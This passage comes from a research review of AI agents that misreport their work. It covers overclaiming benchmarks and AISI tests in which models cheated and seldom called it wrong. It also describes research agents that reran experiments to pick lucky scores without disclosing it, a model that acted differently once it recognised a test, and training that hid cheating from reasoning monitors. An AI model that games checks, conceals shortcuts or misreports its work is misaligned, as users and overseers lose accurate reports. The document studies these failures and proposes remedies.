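A test from the earlier Fable 5 system card is harder to reconcile with OverclaimBench. According to the company blog Digital Applied (2026), the model has to summarize a coding session in which tests fail and some features are missing, so every case belongs in the eligible set. Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time and Fable 5 only 4.6%. Yet Fable 5 misled the reader in 40 of its 53 incomplete OverclaimBench reviews, or 75%. One possible explanation is that a failed test puts an error message in the session being summarized, but the model can notice an unopened file only by comparing what it read with what it was supposed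 to read. If that is the reason, training a model to admit visible failures may do little to make it report omissions it has to check for.

Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated investigations of each model, in which another model set up difficult situations and a judge scored the responses. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it had completed a task. It scored about the same as other recent models on leaving out important facts and on failing to disclose its own bad or lazy behaviour. A model that stops making false claims but still doesn't tell its user what it skipped has moved closer to Grok-4.6's pattern.

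According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking to admit failure before it released the GPT-5.6 models, but those models misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews.

### Asking the agent directly

A user who doubts an agent's report can ask whether it did anything it shouldn't have, but the agent may not admit it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that all the models in its cybersecurity tests attempted to cheat in some runs. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that was outside the task's scope or against its rules, whether or not the model intended to deceive. When AISI asked the models about their cheating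 afterwards, they didn't consistently acknowledge it, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes AISI's result by saying that most models "would not admit they had done anything wrong". This is stronger than AISI's account, which distinguishes describing an action from admitting it was wrong. Some models described the action but called it permitted, and AISI thinks they may have misunderstood the rules. For someone relying on a report, the description matters more than the admission, because a user who knows about the shortcut can decide whether it was acceptable.

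The samples behind the admission rates are also fairly small. Constantin gives cheating rates of 7.8% to 14.1% for five models over 475 runs each, or between 37 and 67 cheating runs per model. And AISI asked a pointed question that most users would have no reason to ask, so the finding doesn't directly measure how often the models would have mentioned the shortcut in an ordinary closing report.

AISI found that the models frequently didn't discuss the cheating in their working reasoning, and that Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning at all for the action in question. An audit that compared reasoning with answers would therefore have missed the cheating in many of these runs. AISI found it by having another language model examine the actions as well as the reasoning. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds.

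### Are the newest models more honest?

Anthropic's falling rates suggest that agents are misreporting their work less often, at least when it comes to outright false claims. But a model may report more carefully because it recognizes a test. For the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during simulated investigations. It found signs in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how much of any improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

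Anthropic's release announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026), reports that testers found the new models clearer communicators than their predecessors. Two days later, in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) questioned the accuracy of Fable 5.2's accounts of its work. On an unfinished benchmark for cheating, the model cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best. The benchmark's grader had flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions, but the model's descriptions made the flags look like grading errors. On closer inspection, the numbers in those descriptions differed slightly from the ones in the code, and the differences materially changed what the solutions did. Under the coding scheme above, this is numerical discordance, probably major.

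The same post describes a test of whether the model behaves differently when it knows it is being measured. In one environment designed to tempt models into taking a shortcut, Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

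This evidence is thin. It comes from a couple of days' work that peralice calls "very tentative", and the 34% and 7% come from a single artificial environment, chosen because it seemed likely to be revealing. After a reader's comment, peralice dropped the original title, which had called the model paranoid. peralice provisionally concludes that Fable 5.2 lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5, and is clearly better only on recognizable tests. Still, the false descriptions at first misled someone who was looking for cheating and could check the code.

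## Do AI research agents report selectively?

Some AI research agents report selectively. In the clearest case, two agents struggling to improve a training method reran nearly identical experiments to get better scores by chance, and their write-ups barely mentioned it. Auditors have more often recorded papers that misdescribe the work itself, which is mostly what researchers found when they checked 135 agent-written papers against the code and logs.

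These agents come closer to journal research than other agents, because they run experiments and then write a full paper about them. Their reports can go wrong in several ways. In the earlier example, the image classifier's 12 runs averaged 80.9%, and the best reached 82.4%. Reporting 85%, which no run produced, would be invention. Reporting only the 82.4% would be selection. Presenting the 82.4% as a score on new images when it came from the old ones would misattribute a real number. Calling the gain "robust" would be favourable framing, which can mislead even when every number is correct.

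### Papers that don't match the work

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked nine agents to write follow-up papers on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed the problems from their own work and set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. The agents received the original paper with its code and data, and had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it, up to five times, to let it review and improve its submission.

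Each submission contained a paper, its code and the execution logs. An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, compared the three using a list of integrity criteria written for each problem. Among other things, the numbers in the paper had to trace to the logs, and the method described in the paper had to match the code. The task description gave the agents the rules in full. The judge graded every submission four times, and a criterion counted as met only if at least three of the four verdicts were favourable. A submission had to meet every criterion to pass, and there were about 18 on average.

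Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents failed on all 90 of theirs. The strict pass mark explains little of this result, since requiring only 90% of the criteria would have raised the total to 31, all from the same three agents. All 135 submissions belong in the denominator because none met all of the scientist's conditions, so each had a shortfall to disclose.

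Lee and colleagues sorted the violations into seven categories, and a submission could fall into several:

| Violation | All agents (135 papers) | Three best agents (45) | Other six agents (90) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper doesn't match the code | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Numbers contradict the evidence | 85 | 8 | 77 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 | 7 | 61 |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 | 5 | 18 |
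| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Half of the papers contained a false claim of completed work, which is an overclaim in the coding scheme above. Code that faked results outright was very rare. The 85 papers with contradictory numbers are harder to classify, because a wrong number may be invented or come from another experiment. Misattribution seems more common, since *Beyond fabrication* reports that about four in five of the unsupported numbers in a hand-checked sample existed somewhere in the agent's files.

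AI research agents sometimes fabricate results. According to R&D World, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", although that wording doesn't indicate how often this happens. MLR-Bench, an earlier benchmark, found fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of coding-agent tasks, but that figure doesn't separate fabricated results from those invalidated by mistakes.

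False claims can also come from poor checking, which needs a different remedy from invented results. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. Fable 5 then wrote a completion checker that used the launch program's list instead of the original plan. The checker reported "41/41" runs complete, and later reviews did not catch the four missing experiments. Lee and colleagues read 64 of the runs and found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58.

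The 84% failure rate depends on the judge. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also the agent with the best score, and a different judge passed twice as many papers in a sample of 30. The gap between the three best agents and the rest is wide enough that it would probably remain under a more lenient judge.

### What the integrity check could miss

None of the seven categories is for choosing the best of several runs, and tracing numbers to logs doesn't reveal it.

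The misuse of held-out data, meaning examples reserved for testing a finished method, comes closest to selective reporting. If an agent keeps adjusting its method to score well on those examples, the final score will be too high, for much the same reason that the best of 12 runs would be. Of the four faults that the three best agents committed at all, this one differed least in frequency between them and the weaker agents. It appeared in 11% of the best agents' papers and 20% of the others, whereas false claims of completed work appeared in 16% and 68%. Five cases among the best agents are too few to establish that the problem persists as agents improve, but it is worth watching.

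Detecting selective reporting requires a history of what the agent tried. Lee and colleagues asked for records that would help, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation runs, training logs for every random starting point and a list of attempted work. In 128 of the 135 submissions, the required files or records were inadequate. That count covers many kinds of file, so it isn't a count of submissions that lacked a usable history of runs. Still, the absence of a category for selective reporting isn't evidence that the agents reported everything.

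### Choosing the luckiest runs

The research group Epoch AI directly observed selective reporting in its InnovationEval test. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new technique for improving a language model after its initial training. Their techniques were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had internet access or had seen the SDPO paper.

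When the agents struggled to make progress, both reran almost the same training. As with the image classifier, luck alone can make the best of several runs look like progress. In the transcripts, both agents recognized that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol didn't mention them.

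*Beyond fabrication* reports that the agents submitted their best result for each dataset. This inflates scores more than submitting the single best run. Suppose an agent tries a useless technique 10 times on each of four datasets, and chance moves each score independently with a standard deviation of one point. The run with the best average will beat the true average by about 0.8 points. If the agent instead takes the best score on each dataset, the average will be about 1.5 points too high. The reported scores may also not describe any real model, because they can come from different runs. Investigators who switch a trial's outcome measure after seeing the data benefit from chance in a similar way.

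On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared the techniques after similar amounts of training time and counted only the part of Sol's work within the task's scope. The drop therefore doesn't measure selective reporting alone. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance, although the agent claimed it did.

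Under the coding scheme above, Fable 5's claim is a major case of selective reporting, because the full set of runs doesn't support it. Sol's may be a minor case, because a small improvement remained after the correction. Owen and Bye are unsure how far the reruns reflected intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Simple ignorance is unlikely, given the admissions in the transcripts.

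Both agents also exaggerated how original their work was. They had based their techniques on existing ones, as their working reasoning showed, but barely acknowledged this in their write-ups. GPT-6 Astra, which came out later and had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" while it worked, then left SDPO out of its description of the technique. Auditors can find an omission like this by comparing the write-up with the working reasoning and the execution record, but not by checking the numbers.

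Two agents on one task are too few to show how often research agents select their results. But both agents did so knowing how it would affect their scores, and neither disclosed it properly, so this behavior is unlikely to be extremely rare.

### A large improvement in something that doesn't work

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, ran eight agents on 100 research tasks based on published papers and examined the 800 resulting runs. One agent raised a detection score from 0.015 to 0.15 and headlined this as a 9.8-fold improvement, although neither score came from a working detector.

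The headline's arithmetic is correct, allowing for rounding, and the headline would be reasonable if the new detector were useful. But when the starting score is close to zero, even a trivial gain produces a large ratio. Articles about failed trials do something similar when they emphasise how much the treated patients improved. A fair headline would have given the scores instead of the ratio and said that the detector still didn't work. The fault is favourable framing, and it is major if readers conclude that the agent has built a working detector.

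Fei and colleagues grouped the agents' failures into 45 patterns. They argue that most occur because agents don't properly check what they have written against what they found, or revise it when it doesn't hold up. If so, some favourable framing may come from agents that never consider how much a result shows. The researchers saw the same patterns in all eight agents and attribute them to the models, not to the software that runs them. Their design tests this only weakly, because each model ran in just one such program, and six of the eight agents used Claude Code.

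In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, 21 of 135 papers (16%) contained misleading comparisons or conclusions. Far more contained false claims of completed work. The 16% figure may be an undercount, since wording is harder to judge than whether an experiment took place.

### Agents that gave up attractive claims

Not all the evidence suggests that agents write flattering reports. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper. The original papers' human authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and firmly rejected both.

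The papers were poor, but the agents had dropped marketable claims and reported negative results instead. A coordinating agent also caught five misreports by its subagents before the final draft. This shows that an agent can correct its subagents' claims before a reader sees them, but we can't calculate a success rate because nobody knows how many misreports it missed. In OverclaimBench, by contrast, making agents use subagents didn't make their reports more honest.

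Dropping a claim that the data don't support is good practice, provided that the paper still reports the result that undermined it. But Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents rejected hypotheses using small datasets they had assembled by hand or generated artificially, then presented the outcomes as substantive findings, even though such small experiments can easily miss a real effect. Hemming and colleagues found the same error in abstracts of clinical trials. Coding schemes designed to detect spin would usually miss it in the agents' papers too.

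The agents could probably have done better, since both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Their instructions told them to get AI reviews of their drafts, and in dozens of rounds those reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings, so the reviews seem to have made the papers more candid without improving the research much.

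GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar mixture on one of Lee and colleagues' problems. Its method beat the baseline on one split of the data but did worse when Sol fitted it to the full dataset. The method also missed its target for learning from less data and did worse on all three new materials. Sol stopped trying to improve it and wrote a paper that reported these limitations. The researchers classify this as insufficient backtracking, in which an agent notices an unmet requirement and then documents it or settles for a weaker solution. They found it in 34 of the 64 runs they read. This is disappointing as research, but an agent that admits it missed the target at least gives readers what they need to judge the paper.

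### How much depends on the task and the instructions

The same model can report well on one task and badly on another. GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed its method's failures in that paper but did not disclose its reruns in InnovationEval. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped unsupported claims in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, but all 15 of its papers failed the integrity check used by Lee and colleagues, and nine contained false claims of completed work.

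The agents' goals may explain part of the difference. InnovationEval's goal was a technique that would score better than a strong baseline, and lucky reruns raise a score whether or not the technique works. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper good enough for a top conference, and the AI reviewers could object to an unsupported claim. The studies also assessed the work differently. The human authors in the Kirgis study judged the quality of the research, and nobody checked the papers against a list of 18 integrity criteria, so some of Opus 4.8's apparent improvement may come from an easier test of honesty.

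Wording may matter too. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, believes cheating rates can depend on a task's exact phrasing and on the prompts in the software that runs the model. METR tried to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long it would take a person. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if METR left those attempts out. METR published all three figures and explained why it didn't trust them. A comparable write-up from Sol in InnovationEval would have given the number of reruns and the typical score alongside the best one.

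Agents don't always follow clearly stated rules. Those in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues were given the integrity requirements, and 114 papers still failed. Those in the Kirgis study ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. A requirement to list every run might still reduce selective reporting, but these studies didn't test the same agent on the same task with and without one. The software that launches the training jobs could also keep the list, so readers wouldn't have to rely on the agent to disclose it.

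## What in training could produce the gap?

A developer can unintentionally train a model to mislead its users. Some training methods don't score disclosure, and experiments suggest that candour can then vary almost by chance from one training run to the next. Others score a failure that looks like a success higher than an admitted failure. That should push models towards concealment, although the evidence is less direct. Training can also remove signs of misbehaviour from the working reasoning without changing the behaviour. An audit would then find fewer gaps, even though users learned no more than before.

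### When only the result counts

Reasoning models learn much of their skill through outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the final results, and training makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely. Young hypothesizes that this is why so many answers left out hints that the reasoning had mentioned. The model is rewarded for using a hint if it leads to a high-scoring answer, and it isn't penalized for leaving the hint out of that answer. The hint experiment used finished models, so it couldn't show what a different reward would have done.

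Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the models themselves in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* Their main task was Countdown, in which a model has to combine four numbers to reach a target. From 2, 3, 5 and 7, for example, it could make 41 as 5 × 7 + 2 × 3. A program can check every answer and identify the failed attempts with certainty. The researchers first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to admit its failures in a set sentence. They then trained it for 300 steps with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions and ignored admissions. They repeated this training 20 times with different random seeds.

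The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the test problems, but they varied much more in the share of their failures they reported, which ranged from 26% to 90%. The average was 63%, compared with 68% before the reinforcement learning. Ten runs ended above the starting level and ten below it.

If disclosure declined only because it went unrewarded, it should have declined in nearly all the runs. Young's hypothesis therefore needs another cause besides the absence of a reward, at least for models like this one. Feng and colleagues also measured a slightly different behaviour. They checked whether the model admitted its failure in its response, not whether an admission in its reasoning also appeared in the answer.

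Tiny differences between training runs could lead to very different disclosure rates. In one experiment, the researchers kept the seed and the data fixed and changed only how the computer divided each batch of examples, which affects only rounding. Disclosure ranged from 19% to 85%. Repeating a run with identical settings reproduced it exactly. In another experiment, they saved a model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times, varying only the randomness in its later attempts. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the final disclosure rates ranged from 11% to 88%.

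The same thing happened to a phrase that has nothing to do with failure. Feng and colleagues taught the model to write "Thanks for the question" in half of its responses, with no rule about when. After reinforcement learning, some models never wrote it and others wrote it 90% of the time. When the researchers tied the phrase to a visible marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. The reward didn't depend on following the rule, so a clear cue was enough to preserve the habit. Failure may be a poorer cue because the model has to detect it first.

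Scoring only results does create one bias against candour. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem and makes all the text of a below-average attempt less likely. Honest admissions appear only in failed attempts, so training makes them less likely along with the mistakes. Feng and colleagues found this effect in all 517 relevant groups of attempts. When they exempted the admissions from this penalty in three pairs of runs, disclosure rose by 19 percentage points. But three larger experiments, with 15 to 20 pairs each, found no clear change in average disclosure. Nobody has shown that this bias explains much of the missing disclosure.

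The instability also appeared in a second small model, OLMo-2-1B, and on a second task, but not to the same degree in Gemma, Phi-4 or a distilled version of Qwen, which had only three runs each. Across 19 runs of a larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of failures that ended in a false claim of success ranged from 2% to 59%. A developer who trains a model once and checks only its accuracy wouldn't know how often it falsely claims success when it fails.

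### Graders that see only the result

For some tasks, no program can check the answer, so developers train on people's judgement instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If these people can't tell a correct answer from a persuasive wrong one, both get the same reward.

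In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to programming problems and to questions about long stories. RLHF made the model better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original experiment's code. The reward model for the story questions received only the question, two possible answers and the model's argument, without the story. The model in training saw a severely shortened story, which lacked the information needed for the correct answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment, their trained models chose the same letter for about 98% of the questions. One of the original researchers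 told them that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either, but those judges had other help.

With full stories and several other changes, including a newer base model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72% (guessing gives 50%), so the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. Chandna and colleagues then withheld the stories from the reward model again and shortened them for the model in training, but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to be right, but doesn't by itself explain why accuracy originally fell. Chandna and colleagues reran only one setting and didn't repeat the test with human readers. They accept that training on human approval can reward a model for misleading people.

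The faulty experiment is a fair illustration of a different problem. A grader who hasn't seen the story can reward an argument only for how plausible it sounds. A grader who reads an agent's closing report but not its execution record has much the same problem.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* blames this kind of grading for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overselling their work. In one case, an agent ran a script to set up some computers and reported that the job was done, even though the script had printed errors. In another, an agent that had to convert a program to a new design wrote new functions but left the program using the old ones. It presented this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When the user asked such agents whether they had completed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't.

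The post attributes the gap to training on hard-to-check tasks, which it suggests rewarded models for skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious and for not mentioning the omission. This is a guess based on one person's use of the models on unusually difficult jobs, without access to Anthropic's training. The post also considers a simpler cause, that a model might stop early because training penalised long attempts or because attempts that ran out of space failed. That would explain the unfinished work but not the misleading report.

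### Testing whether a model follows its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that training can teach a model to serve its grader. The researchers studied copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at successive stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

The researchers made two versions of each saved copy and trained them further on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One version read that graders reward a certain coding style, while another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite style. The other version read the reverse. If $r_1$ is how often the first version uses the style and $r_2$ is how often the second does, then

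$$\text{grader gap} = r_1 - r_2$$

For example, if the first version uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer over the grader would have a negative gap. Making the grader and the developer disagree helps to rule out that the model is only copying whatever style it has just read about.

The grader gap tended to grow during the o3 run. In documents where two other authorities conflicted, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed comparatively flat and near zero. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that another team had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

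They then replaced coding style with honesty. Some documents described graders that reward finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others described the reverse. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish the task. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. Beliefs about the grader had little effect on the early copy's behaviour but a large effect on the late copy's.

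These tests suggest that a model can learn to be honest only when it believes that honesty earns the reward. Such a model would do well in an audit it recognized and might report quite differently elsewhere. However, the tests measured broken promises and false records rather than ordinary closing reports, and they don't show that grading causes misleading summaries in released models, which do get safety training.

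### When does honesty pay?

A small invented example shows how the incentive works. An agent has failed at a task and has to write its closing report. The grader gives 1 point for a success and $a = 0.2$ points for an honest account of a failure. If the agent presents the failure as a success, the grader catches it with probability $d$ and subtracts a penalty of $P$ points. Otherwise the agent gets the full point. On average, concealment earns

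$$(1 - d) - dP$$

Suppose the grader catches 30% of false reports and gives them nothing, so that $P = 0$. Concealment then earns 0.7 points on average, 3.5 times as much as honesty. Honesty pays better only if

$$d > \frac{1 - a}{1 + P}$$

| Penalty for a false report | Honesty pays if the grader catches more than |
| --- | --- |
| 0 points | 80% |
| 1 point | 40% |
| 3 points | 20% |
| 15 points | 5% |

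At a detection rate of 30%, the penalty has to be more than about 1.67 points. If the agent sometimes writes both kinds of report, training will tend to favour whichever has scored better, without the agent having to do this calculation.

The formula also helps explain the Countdown result. The program there caught every wrong answer, but it gave a wrong answer the same score whether the model admitted the error or concealed it, so the reward did not favor either.

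Using a huge penalty to make up for weak detection can remove the agent's incentive to solve the task, because graders also make false accusations. Suppose the penalty is 15 points and the grader wrongly flags 5% of honest reports of success. A real success then earns an average of 0.95 − 0.05 × 15, or 0.2 points, which is no more than the agent gets for admitting failure. Raising the reward for admissions also weakens the incentive. At 0.6 points per admission, a detection rate just over 40% is enough to deter false claims of success without any penalty, but solving the task then earns the agent only 0.4 points more than admitting failure, instead of 0.8.

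*Steering RL Training* found a similar trade-off in experiments on models that exploited flaws in coding tests. Penalising the attempts that a monitor flagged prevented more cheating than screening them out of the training data. But when the monitor was less accurate, penalties harmed the model's coding ability more than screening did. In some cases the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor.

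An investigator whose trial has failed may face a similar incentive if journals and employers prefer positive results and reviewers see only the article. But an investigator who gets caught can lose a reputation built over many years, so even a small risk may be a deterrent. A model in training has no career to protect, and the only penalty is the one its developer has put into the reward. It also goes through far more graded attempts than any investigator publishes trials. However, a developer can change the reward, retrain the model and measure the difference, which nobody can do with investigators.

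Redwood Research writes that a colleague who oversold work and hid problems as often as these agents did would seem "pathologically dishonest". It adds that traits found together in people may not occur together in AI systems, so the comparison is a poor guide to what else a model might do.

### When training changes the reasoning

A developer who can read a model's working reasoning may want to penalise the model for writing that it plans to cheat. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2025 with a model that cheated on coding tasks. The model learned to keep the plan out of its reasoning but went on cheating. For this reason, OpenAI has a policy against grading the reasoning.

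Developers have still graded chains of thought by accident during training. OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had done so in some training runs for released models. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could read the reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic made a similar mistake in around 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, which counts this as at least the company's second such incident.

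Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* considers a scenario in which a model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging, but grading the reasoning during training might have suppressed other signs that the model had bad goals. A line in which the model admits a small shortcut is closer to these other signs, and an audit of summaries depends on such lines.

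Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning could distort an audit, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model relies on a misleading hint in 100 answers. Its reasoning mentions the hint in 90 cases, and its answer also mentions it in 30 of those, so an auditor finds 60 gaps between reasoning and summary. The developer then penalises mentions of hints in the reasoning. The model follows the hint just as often, but its reasoning now mentions it in only 40 cases, including the 30 in which the answer does too. The auditor now finds 10 gaps, a fall of five sixths, because the reasoning has become a less complete record of what influenced the model. In 70 of the 100 cases, the answer still doesn't tell the user about the hint.

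An auditor can guard against this by also reporting how often the *answers* disclose a planted influence, since that figure doesn't depend on the reasoning. For agents, the auditor can also check the execution record. But some faults leave no trace in an agent's actions, and *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

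Leaving the reasoning ungraded may not be enough to protect it. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training aimed at one can change the other. Young points to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning mixed languages and became hard to read under a reward that didn't grade it. In the Countdown experiments, Feng and colleagues found that 92% to 95% of the models' drift from their starting point came before the place where an admission could begin. That part also makes up about nine tenths of a failed response, so most of the drift would be expected to fall there. But the finding does show that a reward for results alone changes the reasoning as well as the report. It is still conjecture that such a reward also teaches models to leave out what would look bad, since text can change, or even become unreadable, without concealing anything in particular.

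### Rewarding or preserving candour

The obvious remedy is to reward admissions, as OpenAI did with gpt-5-thinking. In a small test with one random seed, Feng and colleagues found that such a reward could create or restore failure reports. The reward worked only while the model still wrote these reports occasionally. In their coding experiments, it had no effect once the reports had disappeared, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior the model produces.

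Their main remedy was to preserve the model's existing candour. During training, they penalised the model for drifting from its starting version, but only in well-formed responses that gave a wrong answer. In the small Countdown model, this penalty, which they call anchoring, roughly halved the spread in disclosure between runs (the standard deviation fell from 0.189 to 0.089) and lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Slower learning accounts for part of the improvement, since models trained without the penalty also varied less when they were about as accurate as the anchored ones.

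The effect was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model. Without anchoring, on average, 27% of its failures ended in a false claim of success and 21% in silence. With anchoring, these shares fell to 14% and 2%, and accuracy rose by about 7 points. That result comes from one model on one task. Anchoring also requires a starting model that already reports candidly. In coding experiments with a faulty reward that favoured claims of having passed the tests, even anchoring combined with a reward for disclosure didn't reliably preserve accurate reports.

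OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes another approach, which scores honesty separately from the answer. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a second text, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores only the confession, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. In the example above, the agent could keep its point for a false report and earn another by confessing to it.

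In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect confession training to work even with an imperfect grader. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a cheat, cheating earns more reward on average. The confession is much easier to get right, because the model only has to point to the cheat and the grader only has to check it. Even if the grader accepts a false denial half of the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average as long as the grader accepts a true admission more than half of the time.

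OpenAI tested this with a deliberately weak grader. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that didn't have that many words. During training, the grader caught fewer of the failures in the answers. The model's confessions became more accurate, even though the same grader scored them. By the end, the model confessed to nearly all of its failures on this task.

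On a wider set of tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained version of GPT-5 Thinking broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI describes this as a share of all responses, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher. If a fifth of the responses had broken an instruction, for example, the model would have failed to confess to 22% of the violations. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little computation and data.

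In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues used a somewhat improved form of the training and compared confessions before and after it. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had behaved badly, training made it more likely to name the instruction it had broken instead of saying it was unsure. The results got worse on one test, in which the model learns that OpenAI won't release it if it scores above 50%. The trained model often admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to stay below the threshold. Under the coding scheme for summaries, that would be an omission, probably a major one.

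Confessions also seem less useful for detecting hidden influences like those in Young's experiment. Barak and colleagues gave a monitor either the model's confession or its working reasoning and tested whether the monitor could detect the effect of things like hints. In many cases it did worse with the confession, perhaps because following a hint doesn't clearly break an instruction. But confessions also work for answers the model produced without written reasoning, so they might remain useful if reasoning becomes harder to read.

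According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. So an agent that has lost track of which files it opened might repeat in its confession the false claim that it reviewed them all. Even when the model does confess, it can still hide the failure in its public summary, so users benefit only if the developer shows them the confession or uses it to fix the summary.

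## Which peer-review checks have worked in journals?

Peer review removes some misleading reporting from journal articles, but most attempts to make it remove more have failed. A check works only if someone notices the fault and someone fixes it before readers see the article. Reviewers whose only task is to compare a manuscript with an earlier record notice far more faults than ordinary reviewers do. Getting the faults fixed seems to depend on having someone who keeps checking until the authors respond, and even then the same fault may survive in another article about the same study.

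### Ordinary review

The 128 non-randomized studies in which Lazarus and colleagues found so much spin had all passed peer review. A follow-up compared the submitted manuscripts with the published versions and examined the reviewers' reports. Reviewers had identified 123 examples of spin across 70 manuscripts (55%), and the authors completely deleted 82 of those examples (67%). But in 97 reports (76%), the abstract's conclusions contained spin that no reviewer had identified.

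Detection was therefore the weaker step, particularly in the part of the article that most people read. Reviewers also asked the authors to add spin in 19 cases (15%), and the authors did so in 11 of them.

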